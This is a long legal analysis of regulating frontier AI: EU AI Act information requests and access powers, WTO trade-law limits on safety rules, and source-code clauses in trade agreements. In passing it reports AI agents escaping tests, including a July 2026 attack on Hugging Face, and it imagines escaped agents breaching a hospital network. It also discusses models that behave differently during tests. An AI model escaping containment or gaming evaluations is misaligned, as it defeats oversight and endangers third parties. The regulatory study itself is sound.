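The safety questions covered the developers' safeguards, their use of outside experts to test models, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,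 which calls informal dialogues the "first tool of choice" and formal powers an option when dialogues are not enough.

Sources also disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq and dpa-AFX call the requests binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but must answer one made by formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

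For general-purpose models, however, the European Commission's text of *Article 91* makes no such distinction. The provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The requests were therefore binding, even though their title included the word "simple". The Commission should still drop that word, because a company that ignored a request could argue that the title had misled it.

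In mid-October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported an investigation into the two companies and requests about their escaped agents. It lists the same topics as in August (safety, outside evaluation and monitoring), so it may have been describing the earlier requests. In early November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO that investigations were a possible later step, which suggests the Commission had not opened one.

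The companies had answered the August questions, but the AI Office was still analysing their replies in November. Stan reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request. The Act's scientific panel assists the unit, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

The European Commission can also gather evidence without the developer's help. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites companies that build products on a model to report violations by the model's provider. These companies often have an office in the EU and see every day how the model behaves, although they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. A separate tool lets people who work with model providers report violations securely.

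### If the developer leaves, refuses or has published the weights

Enforcement against a foreign developer depends heavily on whether the company wants access to the market, as two Italian data protection cases show. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then returned about a month later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In January 2025, the authority questioned the companies behind DeepSeek, which replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

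The EU can expect most large developers to behave like OpenAI, because few would give up hundreds of millions of potential customers. A small country has less bargaining power. If it demands costly tests that no other country requires, a developer may leave, and local companies would lose a useful tool. Withdrawal also provides only limited protection, because a model that nobody sells in Europe can still help someone elsewhere plan a cyberattack on a European hospital.

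If a developer stays in the EU market but ignores an order, the Commission can fine it for that on top of any fine for the original violation. This should work against a company with a European subsidiary and large European contracts. If the company has neither, the EU would probably have to rely on app stores and hosting platforms to cooperate voluntarily, because Article 93 gives it no power over them.

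Article 93 does not explain how a provider should withdraw or recall weights it has already published. The provider can remove its own download page and ask hosting platforms to delete their copies, but private copies would remain. A fine may deter the provider's next release, but it would not make the weights already published any safer.

The Commission may not have enough time to issue an order before a developer publishes a model's weights. Developers that sign the Code of Practice generally do not have to send the AI Office their full risk report until they put a model on the market. A law could require the report earlier, perhaps 30 days before the developer publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office would then have a month to test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to wait.

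## Do world trade rules limit what a safety law can require?

An order to delay a foreign model's release for a month may protect the public, but it also restricts trade, and the developer's home government can complain about it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules leave governments much freedom to regulate dangerous products, but are stricter about laws that favour local companies or restrict trade more than necessary. Which rules apply depends on whether a frontier model is a good or a service, and WTO members have disagreed about how to classify digital products since the 1990s.

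### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO's main rules on product requirements are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers only goods. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, concludes that trade in AI can involve both goods and services. The hard cases to classify are what he calls "e-products", such as music, which a seller can deliver on a disc or as a file. Developers can also deliver model weights either way.

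| How the model reaches the customer | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Built into an imported robot or car | Good |
| On an imported hard drive | Probably a good |
| As a download | Disputed |
| Through an API | Service |

According to Sekine, the EU favours applying the services rules to digital products, even when a seller could deliver the same product in physical form. A laboratory that publishes model weights for free might be supplying neither a good nor a service, and so may not be trading at all. However, the GATS definition of supplying a service includes distribution and doesn't mention payment.

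The TBT Agreement binds every WTO member for all goods, while the most demanding GATS rules bind a country only in the sectors it has agreed to open. In a 1997 case about bananas, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the WTO's dispute panels, held that a single measure can fall under both goods and services rules. Drafters should therefore check a frontier AI law against both agreements.

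### Product rules under the TBT Agreement

The TBT Agreement's strictest duties apply to "technical regulations", which are mandatory documents that set out the characteristics of an identifiable group of products, or the related processes and production methods.

A law that required every model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents would regulate a product characteristic. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours regulates the company, so it probably falls outside the definition of a technical regulation. A duty to secure model weights is harder to classify. In a 2014 case about seal products, the Appellate Body held that a production method must have a sufficient connection with the product's characteristics. Stealing a copy of a model doesn't change how the model works, so a security duty may lack that connection. But in 2024 a panel took a broader view in a dispute over palm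 oil, and treated a biofuel's eligibility to count as renewable energy as a product characteristic. By analogy, a government could argue that being "adequately tested" is a characteristic of a model.

Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, focuses on the TBT Agreement because governments already notify AI rules to its committee and standards bodies are writing many AI standards. She argues that the WTO could offer binding rules and a system for settling disputes, which most international AI initiatives lack. But she considers whether AI fits the agreement at all an open problem, and adds that governments lack a common terminology and that the technology is adaptable. Adaptability is a particular problem for frontier models. Product rules usually assume that the product on sale is the one that was tested, but a developer can update a model behind an API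 every week.

If a frontier duty is a technical regulation, it must not discriminate. Article 2.1, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires a country to give imported products treatment "no less favourable" than it gives like domestic products (national treatment) or like products from any other country (most-favoured-nation treatment). A neutrally worded rule can still discriminate. In 2009 the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The Appellate Body found discrimination in 2012 because the difference in treatment did not come only from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

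A compute threshold could raise the same issue. Customers may regard two chatbots as close substitutes even if one took slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to train and the other slightly less. The EU can explain the current threshold as an estimate of where dangerous capabilities begin, but it would need technical evidence for any new threshold that European models fell below.

Article 2.2 adds a necessity test. A technical regulation may restrict trade only as much as is needed to achieve a legitimate objective, and a panel applying the test must consider the risks of not achieving it. The agreement lists safety and national security as legitimate objectives, but others can qualify. The complaining government normally has to propose a reasonably available alternative that restricts trade less and achieves the objective equally well.

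### Notification and complaints in Geneva

A government must notify the WTO of a draft technical regulation that may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow a relevant international standard. It must do so while it can still change the text, and the TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. Other governments can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* describes these concerns mainly as a way to find out more about a measure's scope and implementation.

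The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern in March 2022. According to Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, China initially made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definition in the final Act was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the discussion to explain its law rather than take advice on it. No government appears to have brought a formal dispute over the Act.

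The draft that the EU notified in 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, because legislators added those rules later. The notification therefore gave other governments no chance to comment on the duties that now matter most to frontier developers. A legislature that adds a chapter like this after notifying a draft should notify the new text as well.

The EU's notification doesn't prove that the AI Act is a technical regulation. China once told the committee that it had notified a data regulation only "to show good will". Still, Lachmann finds that governments have recently stopped arguing that digital rules fall outside the TBT Agreement.

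It is less clear whether South Korea notified the WTO of its AI Basic Act, and there is no obvious sign of a WTO complaint about it. Lachmann counts 47 digital trade concerns raised in the TBT Committee up to summer 2025, only two of them against South Korea. In an earlier dispute over a standard for mobile internet software, the Korean government said the standard fell under GATS. It could make the same argument about much of the AI Basic Act. GATS requires governments to inform the WTO of new laws that significantly affect trade in the sectors they have opened, but gives other members no general right to comment on a draft.

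By Lachmann's count, China raised 14 of the 16 digital concerns against the EU, and it has kept raising concerns about new laws. In May 2026, China objected to a draft that would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks (Feng, 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). According to Third World Network, China complained to the WTO's services council that the draft uses "non-technical risks" to target 18 sectors. The AI Act's frontier duties don't single out countries in this way.

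### Services rules under GATS

GATS distinguishes four ways to supply a service. The most important for frontier models is cross-border supply, as when a developer in California sells API access to a customer in Lyon. If a French tourist buys access while visiting California, that is consumption abroad. The developer can also open a subsidiary in Dublin (commercial presence) or send an engineer to Lyon to set up the model (presence of natural persons).

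Each WTO member has a schedule that lists the service sectors it has agreed to open and any limits it keeps on each way of supplying the service. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, most-favoured-nation treatment and transparency apply generally, but market access and national treatment apply only where a country has made specific commitments.

Most of these schedules date from the 1990s, and none has an entry for frontier models. The EU and the United States both made broad commitments on computer services, which could cover access to a model. But the same model can also translate contracts or give medical advice, services that belong to other sectors. A government can't assume that its old commitments exclude new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered online distribution, although China argued that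 it had meant only physical ones.

Where a country has made a market-access commitment, it may not limit the number of suppliers, for example through a quota. Sekine suggests that the AI Act may break this rule if it keeps certain AI services out of the EU. That is plausible for an outright ban, but less so for the Act's frontier duties. A company that has to test a model and protect its weights can still sell it, and the law doesn't limit how many companies may sell one. An order to withdraw one dangerous model would be harder to classify, though it would still differ from a quota on foreign developers.

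Sekine also discusses Article VI, on domestic regulation. WTO negotiators have defined "technical standards" as measures on the characteristics of a service or the manner in which a company supplies it. Many AI safety requirements fit that definition. In sectors a country has opened, Article VI restricts standards that undermine the country's commitments and are more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. The complaining government must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the standard when the country made its commitment. Few governments in 1994 could have expected rules on stolen model weights, so a government challenging a badly designed law could probably meet this condition.

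National treatment works differently under GATS. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body held that a government can't use its regulatory purpose to justify less favourable treatment under the national treatment test itself. It has to rely on an exception instead.

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examines whether the AI Act's bans on certain systems, such as those that manipulate vulnerable people or assign social scores, comply with both agreements. She finds that the bans could restrict market access and discriminate between like goods and services. One difficulty is deciding whether a banned AI service is "like" a permitted one that does a similar job. She also argues that WTO members need to adapt their rules or clarify how those rules apply to AI, but that this is politically difficult.

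This is good evidence that trade law could affect the Act's bans, but weaker evidence that it could affect the Act's frontier duties. *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, Fang's Chinese study of the Act's legality under GATS, also focuses on the bans. Foreign developers can usually comply with frontier duties and keep selling, so a dispute is more likely to be about whether those duties make compliance unnecessarily hard for them.

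### When an exception applies

A law that breaks a GATS rule can still be lawful under the general exceptions in Article XIV. The main goods agreement has a similar article. The TBT Agreement has no equivalent, because it considers a regulation's purpose when deciding whether there is a violation at all. (GATS also has separate security exceptions, which matter most for export controls.)

To use Article XIV, a government has to satisfy three conditions in order:

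1. **A listed aim.** The law must serve an aim in the article, such as protecting public morals, public order, or human life or health.
2. **Necessity.** The law must be necessary for that aim. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the law contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, and then compares the law with less restrictive alternatives.
3. **Fair application.** Under the opening words of the article in the WTO text, the government must not apply the law in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where similar conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

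Preventing mass deaths clearly falls under the aim of protecting human life. Sekine argues that protecting fundamental rights can also count as protecting public morals, which would help the EU defend its broader idea of systemic risk. The American definition of catastrophic risk includes $1 billion in property damage even if nobody dies, and protecting property is not a listed aim. The United States could argue that damage on that scale threatens public order, but under GATS that ground applies only to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A legislator could strengthen the argument by explaining how such damage might threaten hospitals, electricity or other essential services.

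In practice, a government must make a convincing initial case that its safety law is necessary. The complaining country then has to identify a less restrictive alternative before the government needs to explain why it wouldn't work. Sekine, who calls necessity the biggest hurdle, suggests a somewhat heavier burden, in which the EU would need to show that no less restrictive alternative is available.

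### How the United States lost over horse racing

The Appellate Body set out that division of the burden in *US–Gambling* (2005). Antigua and Barbuda had licensed companies that offered online gambling to Americans, and it complained that US federal laws prohibited this trade.

The United States said it had never agreed to open its gambling market. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the American schedule included "other recreational services" and did not exclude gambling. It also held that a complete ban on remote supply broke the market-access rule because it amounted to a quota of zero.

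The United States then argued that its laws protected public morals and public order, because remote gambling made money laundering, fraud and gambling by children easier. The panel had rejected this defence because the United States had not first tried to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, because nobody could know whether talks would produce a solution that protected Americans equally well. It accepted that the laws were necessary.

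The United States still lost part of the case because it couldn't show that it applied the ban fairly. The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races.

Drafters could easily make a similar mistake with AI. Suppose a safety law requires independent tests of every frontier model, but a separate law on industrial policy lets state-funded laboratories release models without them. The tests might be necessary, but the government would struggle to explain why a publicly funded model was safer. Drafters therefore need to check for exemptions in other laws as well as in their own text.

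### Testing a local-audit rule

Consider an invented rule:

> No person may offer a frontier model in this country unless a body located in this country has audited it.

We assume the country has opened its computer services and technical testing services to cross-border supply without limits. The rule affects both the foreign companies that develop and sell models and the foreign auditors that could check them.

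The foreign auditors have the stronger complaint. A firm in Toronto can't sell its audits from Canada, however good they are. Letting it open a local office wouldn't answer the complaint, because the country promised to allow supply from abroad. Canada could argue, as in *US–Gambling*, that banning supply from abroad amounts to a quota of zero. It could also claim a breach of national treatment, because an equally qualified local firm can do the work.

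Foreign developers would have a more difficult claim. The rule requires the same audit from everyone, but a local developer can hire a local firm, while a foreign one has to open its most sensitive records to a firm abroad. Under GATS, identical rules can count as discriminatory if they change the conditions of competition in favour of local companies, but a government doesn't have to compensate foreign companies for disadvantages that come from being foreign.

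If the developer sold models on hard drives, the TBT Agreement would probably treat the audit as a "conformity assessment procedure", a way to check that a product meets a technical regulation or standard. The procedure must not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that the product complies. The agreement encourages governments to admit foreign assessment bodies but does not require them to.

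The government would have to defend the rule under Article XIV. Preventing mass deaths is a listed aim, and an independent audit plausibly helps achieve it, but the government would also have to justify requiring the auditor to be local. Its best argument is that it can search a local auditor's office and punish the auditor for a false report, which it generally can't do abroad.

That is a real advantage, but a less restrictive rule could achieve much the same. The government could approve a foreign auditor only if it agreed to hand over its working papers and appoint a local agent. If the auditor broke its promise, the government could withdraw its approval and refuse to rely on its reports. The original rule would therefore probably fail the necessity test. If the government also excused a popular local start-up from the audit, it would have a fairness problem too.

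The rule could instead say:

> No person may offer a frontier model in this country unless an approved auditor has audited it. The regulator must approve any auditor, wherever established, that proves its technical competence, its independence from the developer and its ability to protect confidential information, and that agrees to give the regulator its working papers on request.

The Toronto firm can now compete from Canada. The rule doesn't limit the number of auditors, and its conditions concern the quality of their work, so little basis remains for a market-access complaint. Because all auditors must meet the same conditions, a national-treatment complaint is also much weaker.

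If another government still challenged the audit requirement, it would need to propose an alternative that protected the public equally well. It might suggest that developers certify their own models. The regulating government could reply that a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to overlook problems, so self-certification offers less protection.

The regulator could still apply the new rule unfairly. If it approved local auditors within a month but left foreign applications unanswered for two years, it would in practice be restoring the original rule. The law should set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons for refusals and allow appeals. The approval criteria should avoid conditions that only local firms can easily meet, such as ten years' experience with the national regulator. If the government worries that an auditor might pass model weights to a foreign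 intelligence service, it should examine that auditor's security and ownership before refusing approval.

The EU's requirement for an authorised representative is a harder case, because it applies only to providers established outside the Union. But different treatment isn't necessarily less favourable. European providers already have an address where the Commission can reach them, and foreign providers can hire a representative and still sell from abroad. The cost could matter for a small company but would probably be minor for a developer that can afford to train a frontier model.

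### Can an unprecedented disaster justify a restriction?

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws aim to prevent, so a government can't prove from past disasters that its rules work. Experts also disagree widely about how likely one is. A complaining country could reasonably argue that a panel can't measure how much an audit contributes to preventing something that has never happened.

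A lenient test would be easy to abuse. If a large enough hypothetical disaster could justify any restriction, a government could shut out foreign models to protect a local company and claim that it was preventing a disaster. In the *Hormones* case of 1998, the Appellate Body held that merely theoretical uncertainty about food safety cannot justify an import ban, because science can never prove that something is completely safe.

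But *Hormones* concerned a separate food-safety agreement that requires governments to base most measures on a risk assessment. GATS and the TBT Agreement don't have the same requirement. The TBT Agreement requires panels to take account of the risks of failing to achieve an objective, and in 2012 the Appellate Body said this includes the gravity of the consequences. A very severe possible harm therefore counts in a government's favour, even when its probability is uncertain.

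Two other cases help governments. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a government can choose its own level of health protection, doesn't have to express a risk in numbers and may rely in good faith on a minority view held by respected scientists. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), it accepted that some measures take time to work and that a government can show how they contribute to their goal through projections or well-supported reasoning. But asbestos and discarded tyres were known dangers, so neither case shows that a panel would accept a purely speculative one.

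The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can escape a test and break into another company's systems. This makes a duty to contain them much easier to justify than it would have been a few years earlier, although the attack did not show that such agents could kill thousands of people.

A panel compares alternatives against the level of protection the government has chosen. Suppose an audit reduces the annual probability of a catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, while cheaper reporting reduces it only to 5 in 10,000. A government that has chosen the lower risk doesn't have to accept reporting as an equally good alternative. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for frontier AI, so the panel would have to judge the government's reasoning and whether it treats similar risks consistently.

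Inconsistency could be a serious weakness of laws that rely only on a compute threshold. If a law covers a large model but not a smaller one with the same dangerous abilities, a complaining country can ask why the government tolerates one risk and not the other. Its case would be particularly strong if most of the smaller models were domestic. A power to designate dangerous models below the threshold, such as the EU's, helps to answer this objection.

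Duties to test models, protect weights and report incidents should be able to meet the necessity requirement, because they restrict trade only moderately and developers can comply from abroad. A ban on every model above a threshold would need much stronger evidence that testing and safeguards are not enough. Legislators can make either kind of law easier to defend by publishing the evidence they relied on, explaining why they rejected milder options and requiring a review as the evidence changes. A court or panel will be more sceptical of reasons that a government invents after a complaint.

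### What a WTO ruling is worth

A government that loses a WTO case is supposed to change its law, but the ruling doesn't cancel the law. If the government doesn't change it, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by suspending trade benefits. After *US–Gambling*, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million. The United States never opened its market to Antigua's gambling companies. A small country that wins a case about AI may have just as much trouble making a large one comply.

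The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. Panels can still decide cases, but the losing government can keep a panel's report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void". Other governments can still use the report's arguments.

More than 50 WTO members have agreed to a temporary arbitration system for appeals in disputes among themselves. The EU and China belong to it and used it in a patent dispute in 2025, so a Chinese challenge to the EU's AI Act could lead to a final decision. The United States has stayed out, and South Korea had not joined by 2025. If the United States challenged the EU's or South Korea's law, the losing side could therefore block a final decision by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members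 to hear the case, unless both governments agreed on another procedure.

Committee discussions take fewer resources, but they can go on for years without changing anything. Lachmann reports that governments raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025. The clarification Soprana wants is also hard to get, because WTO members can't easily agree on new rules and the Appellate Body can't interpret the old ones.

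Foreign governments can still use trade law to raise a specific objection in negotiations. A legislature can often meet that objection by changing one clause, as in the audit example, while keeping the safety requirement.

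## Can a regulator demand access to a model's code and weights?

WTO rules mostly concern discrimination and unnecessary restrictions on trade. Some newer trade agreements add a source-code clause, which stops a government from demanding the code of foreign software even if it makes the same demand of local companies. A regulator can usually still inspect a frontier model under these clauses, but laws that give private auditors permanent access are harder to reconcile with them.

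### What an inspector might need

An inspector who can only send prompts through an API sees only the model's answers. With access to the weights, she can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or study its internal calculations for signs that it behaves differently during tests. With the source code, the programs that train and run the model, she can check whether a safety filter or monitoring system works as the developer claims.

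Reviewing a system's code can reveal things that outside tests miss. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, notes that American academics found the offending section by reviewing the code. Irion considers such review most useful in a targeted investigation of a known problem, because it takes specialised knowledge and a lot of work.

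### The clause in three agreements

The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) contains the source code clause of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which covers eleven Pacific countries and, since December 2024, the United Kingdom, took its clause from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States negotiated and then abandoned. Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) quotes the TPP wording. The EU and the United Kingdom put their clause in the digital trade title of their 2020 trade agreement.

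| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | EU-UK agreement, Article 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected owners | Persons of another party | Persons of another party | Persons of the other party |
| Protected software | Any | Mass-market only, excluding software used for critical infrastructure | Any |
| Mentions algorithms | Yes, if expressed in source code | No | No |
| Applies only to conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | Yes | Yes | No |
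| Exception for regulators | Specific investigations, inspections, examinations and enforcement actions | None of this kind | Laws on public safety "with regard to users online" |

The word "condition" matters because it may not cover every demand for code. A government that bars the sale of a model until it has the code has clearly set a condition for sale. If it instead demands the code after a serious incident and fines a company that refuses, the company can still sell the model, so a literal reader would see no condition. A developer could reply that a large enough daily fine has the same effect as a ban. This argument is especially important under the CPTPP, which has no exception for investigations. The EU-UK clause forbids the demand whether or not market access depends on it, so a government bound by that clause has to rely on an exception.

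APIs make the American and Pacific wording harder to apply. When a customer in Toronto uses a model on a server in Texas, nobody imports the software into Canada, but a tribunal might still find that the customer "uses" it there.

The USMCA chapter also excludes information that a government holds or processes, and measures related to its collection. This exclusion should not be read to cover all demands for code, even though a regulator could argue that they are a way of collecting information. Article 19.16 has a detailed exception for regulators who demand code, which would be unnecessary if the chapter never applied to them.

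The CPTPP clause has further limits. "Mass-market" plainly covers an app that millions of people buy but not a program written for one ministry. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that the developer sells to consumers and, in customised form, to banks. As Irion points out, governments may also require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, as long as they don't demand to see it. The clause is also subject to exceptions and reservations in other chapters, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Chapitre 14*, the French text of the chapter.

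### Which owners can complain?

A source-code clause in a trade agreement doesn't stop a government from demanding code from its own companies or those of countries outside the agreement. Many of the most important cases are therefore not covered. The EU and the United States have no comprehensive trade agreement, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no such clause to invoke against the European Commission, and Chinese developers have none either.

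American law has to respect the USMCA clause for software with Canadian or Mexican owners, and a 2019 agreement with Japan that, according to Irion, largely copies the clause. A Canadian frontier AI law would face a greater obstacle, because most of the developers Canada wanted to inspect would be American, and the USMCA would protect their software.

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated, so it matters which company in a group owns the software. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the EU-UK clause protects its code only if a British company in the group owns that code. A multinational could try to gain protection by assigning software to a subsidiary in a country covered by such a clause.

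### Are weights source code?

None of the three agreements defines source code. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a tribunal starts with a term's ordinary meaning, in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Irion uses a dictionary definition, "a program in a source language", and explains that humans can normally read such programs, but they have to be converted before a computer can run them. She adds that machine-generated code can also be source code.

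Weights don't fit this definition well. Nobody writes them in a programming language, and a separate program has to load them before they do anything.

The USMCA also protects an algorithm, but only one "expressed in that source code". It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A developer could argue that this definition covers the weights because they determine the steps by which the model turns a prompt into an answer, but the weights are in a different file from the source code.

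The developer's best argument is that governments wrote these clauses to stop forced transfers of valuable technology, and a frontier model's weights are usually worth far more than the code that runs them. This is a good reason to amend the treaties, but probably not enough to read "source code" as including weights. Legislators also distinguish between the two. The FRONTIER Act lists model weights, training data, source code and evaluation results separately among the technical materials that a state might demand.

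| What the regulator demands | Is it source code? |
|---|---|
| Programs that train or run the model | Yes |
| Code of a safety filter or monitoring system | Yes |
| Model weights | Probably not |
| Training data | No |
| Test results and safety reports | No |
| Permission to send prompts through an API | Probably not |

Irion disagrees about the last row. She argues that the clause shields APIs from government demands because they are written in source code, and that it would conflict with laws that give researchers access to an interface. Her reading seems too broad, because people can send prompts to a model without seeing the interface's code. Her objection would be stronger against a law that made developers hand over that code.

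A regulator can therefore do a lot of safety testing without triggering the clause. It can query the model, read the developer's test results and probably work with the weights. But it needs an exception to read the programs.

### When a regulator opens a case

Suppose Canada passes a frontier AI law, and an American developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into a hospital network in Ottawa. The Canadian regulator opens a case and orders the developer to show it the code of the test environment and the monitoring system.

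Under the USMCA exception, a regulatory body may require a company to preserve code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The agreement also requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The Canadian order should qualify for the exception because a public authority is asking for the code, for its own use, in a case about a particular event. If the law let the regulator publish the code or share it with Canadian companies, the order would not qualify because it would lack the required safeguards.

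It is less clear whether the regulator could demand access before anything went wrong. Irion reads the exceptions in these agreements as limited to case-by-case enforcement after the fact, but that is probably too narrow for the USMCA, because "inspection" and "examination" normally include routine checks, such as bank examinations. An examination of one named model before its release could count as specific if the regulator stated its purpose and what it needed. A rule requiring every developer to deposit its code with the regulator on release day would be much harder to defend, because the regulator would collect the code without having a particular inspection in mind.

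### Standing access for a private verifier

The FRONTIER Act would give independent verification organisations standing access to information. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, that access covers all information "reasonably necessary" for assessments and ongoing monitoring. This probably includes source code where the verifier needs it, although the access clause does not mention code.

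If a Canadian company owned the code, the American government would have trouble using the USMCA exception. The exception refers to the "regulatory body", but the developer would have to make the code available to a private firm. Ongoing monitoring also isn't obviously a specific examination. The government could answer that the verifier acts on its behalf, since the government licenses it and receives its reports. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, which makes the verifier look more like the company's contractor than part of the government.

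The government could also point out that the bill doesn't make access a condition for releasing a model, although it punishes a refusal to give access with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Registration is a condition, because a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without it, but the form covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not code.

In practice the bill probably wouldn't cause a dispute. American developers can't invoke the USMCA against their own government, and no Canadian or Mexican company seems close to the verifier tier. The compliance auditor, who also gets broad access, is more likely to cause one because the audit requirement starts one tier lower, which a well-funded Canadian laboratory could reach.

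The design would be much riskier for other countries to copy. If Canada adopted it, the largest American developers would all have to open their code to private firms, and they could cite a treaty in objecting.

Other parts of the bill are closer to the exception. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can order an extra assessment after an incident, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. A country bound by the USMCA clause could build on these powers with wording such as:

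> The regulator may require the developer of a named model to make relevant source code, weights and records available to it for a stated examination of that model. The regulator may appoint an expert to examine them on its behalf, and the expert must keep them confidential.

The expert can still come from a private firm. The exception can apply because the regulator demands access, appoints the expert and defines the examination. However, the regulator has to start each examination itself, and a small agency may do so less often than a verifier with a permanent right of access would.

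### Did trade commitments narrow the AI Act?

In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Irion presented an earlier study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. She warned that the EU's negotiating position on source code would limit its ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

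Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. A news report on them, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, describes several requests the Commission's trade department sent to its digital policy department about the draft Act. It concludes that a digital trade agreement led the Commission to restrict access for public authorities and outside auditors. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules with the need for regulatory action* (2023) identifies the agreement as the one with the United Kingdom and says the drafters had first planned broad access to check whether high-risk systems might cause harm.

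The two accounts may well rely on the same documents, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The requests are good evidence that trade officials intervened, but weaker evidence that the drafters would otherwise have kept the broader version, because companies and governments had their own reasons to want less access. Lawyers would need to compare the drafts before and after each request to establish whether the requests caused the change.

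The rules on access to the source code of high-risk systems became stricter after the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have let authorities see the code when necessary to check compliance. Article 74 of the enacted Act adds the condition that they have first exhausted testing and documents or found them insufficient. The Act also removed the access to source code that the proposal would have given private assessment bodies. They can instead examine the trained model and its parameters if nothing else is enough. That change fits a treaty that protects code but not weights, though the EU may have made it for other reasons.

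Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can do this to check compliance if its requests for information have not produced enough. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, without requesting information first. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, and give reasons for the request.

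The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 explicitly covers access to source code, weights and the servers that host the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to every level that the developer gives its own employees. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported that the March draft already covered code, weights and servers. The Commission should win if a developer objects that Article 92 never mentions weights, because Article 92 gives access to the model, and a model cannot work without its weights.

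Article 92 could still conflict with the EU-UK agreement if a British company owned the code. The agreement's exception for public safety would probably cover an evaluation of whether a model helps hackers. It fits an evaluation of whether a model helps with biological attacks less easily, because it refers to public safety "with regard to users online", and the victims of such an attack need not have been online. An evaluation of a developer's copyright policy has nothing to do with public safety, so a demand for source code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which involve a necessity test much like the WTO's. The Commission could avoid the problem by asking for the policy and the training records instead.

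### Trade secrets and what the public sees

Article 10 of the WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) gives computer programs copyright protection. Article 39 protects information, including code, that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it that way. Unpublished weights easily meet this test, so they are probably trade secrets even though they aren't source code, but they lose that status once the developer publishes them.

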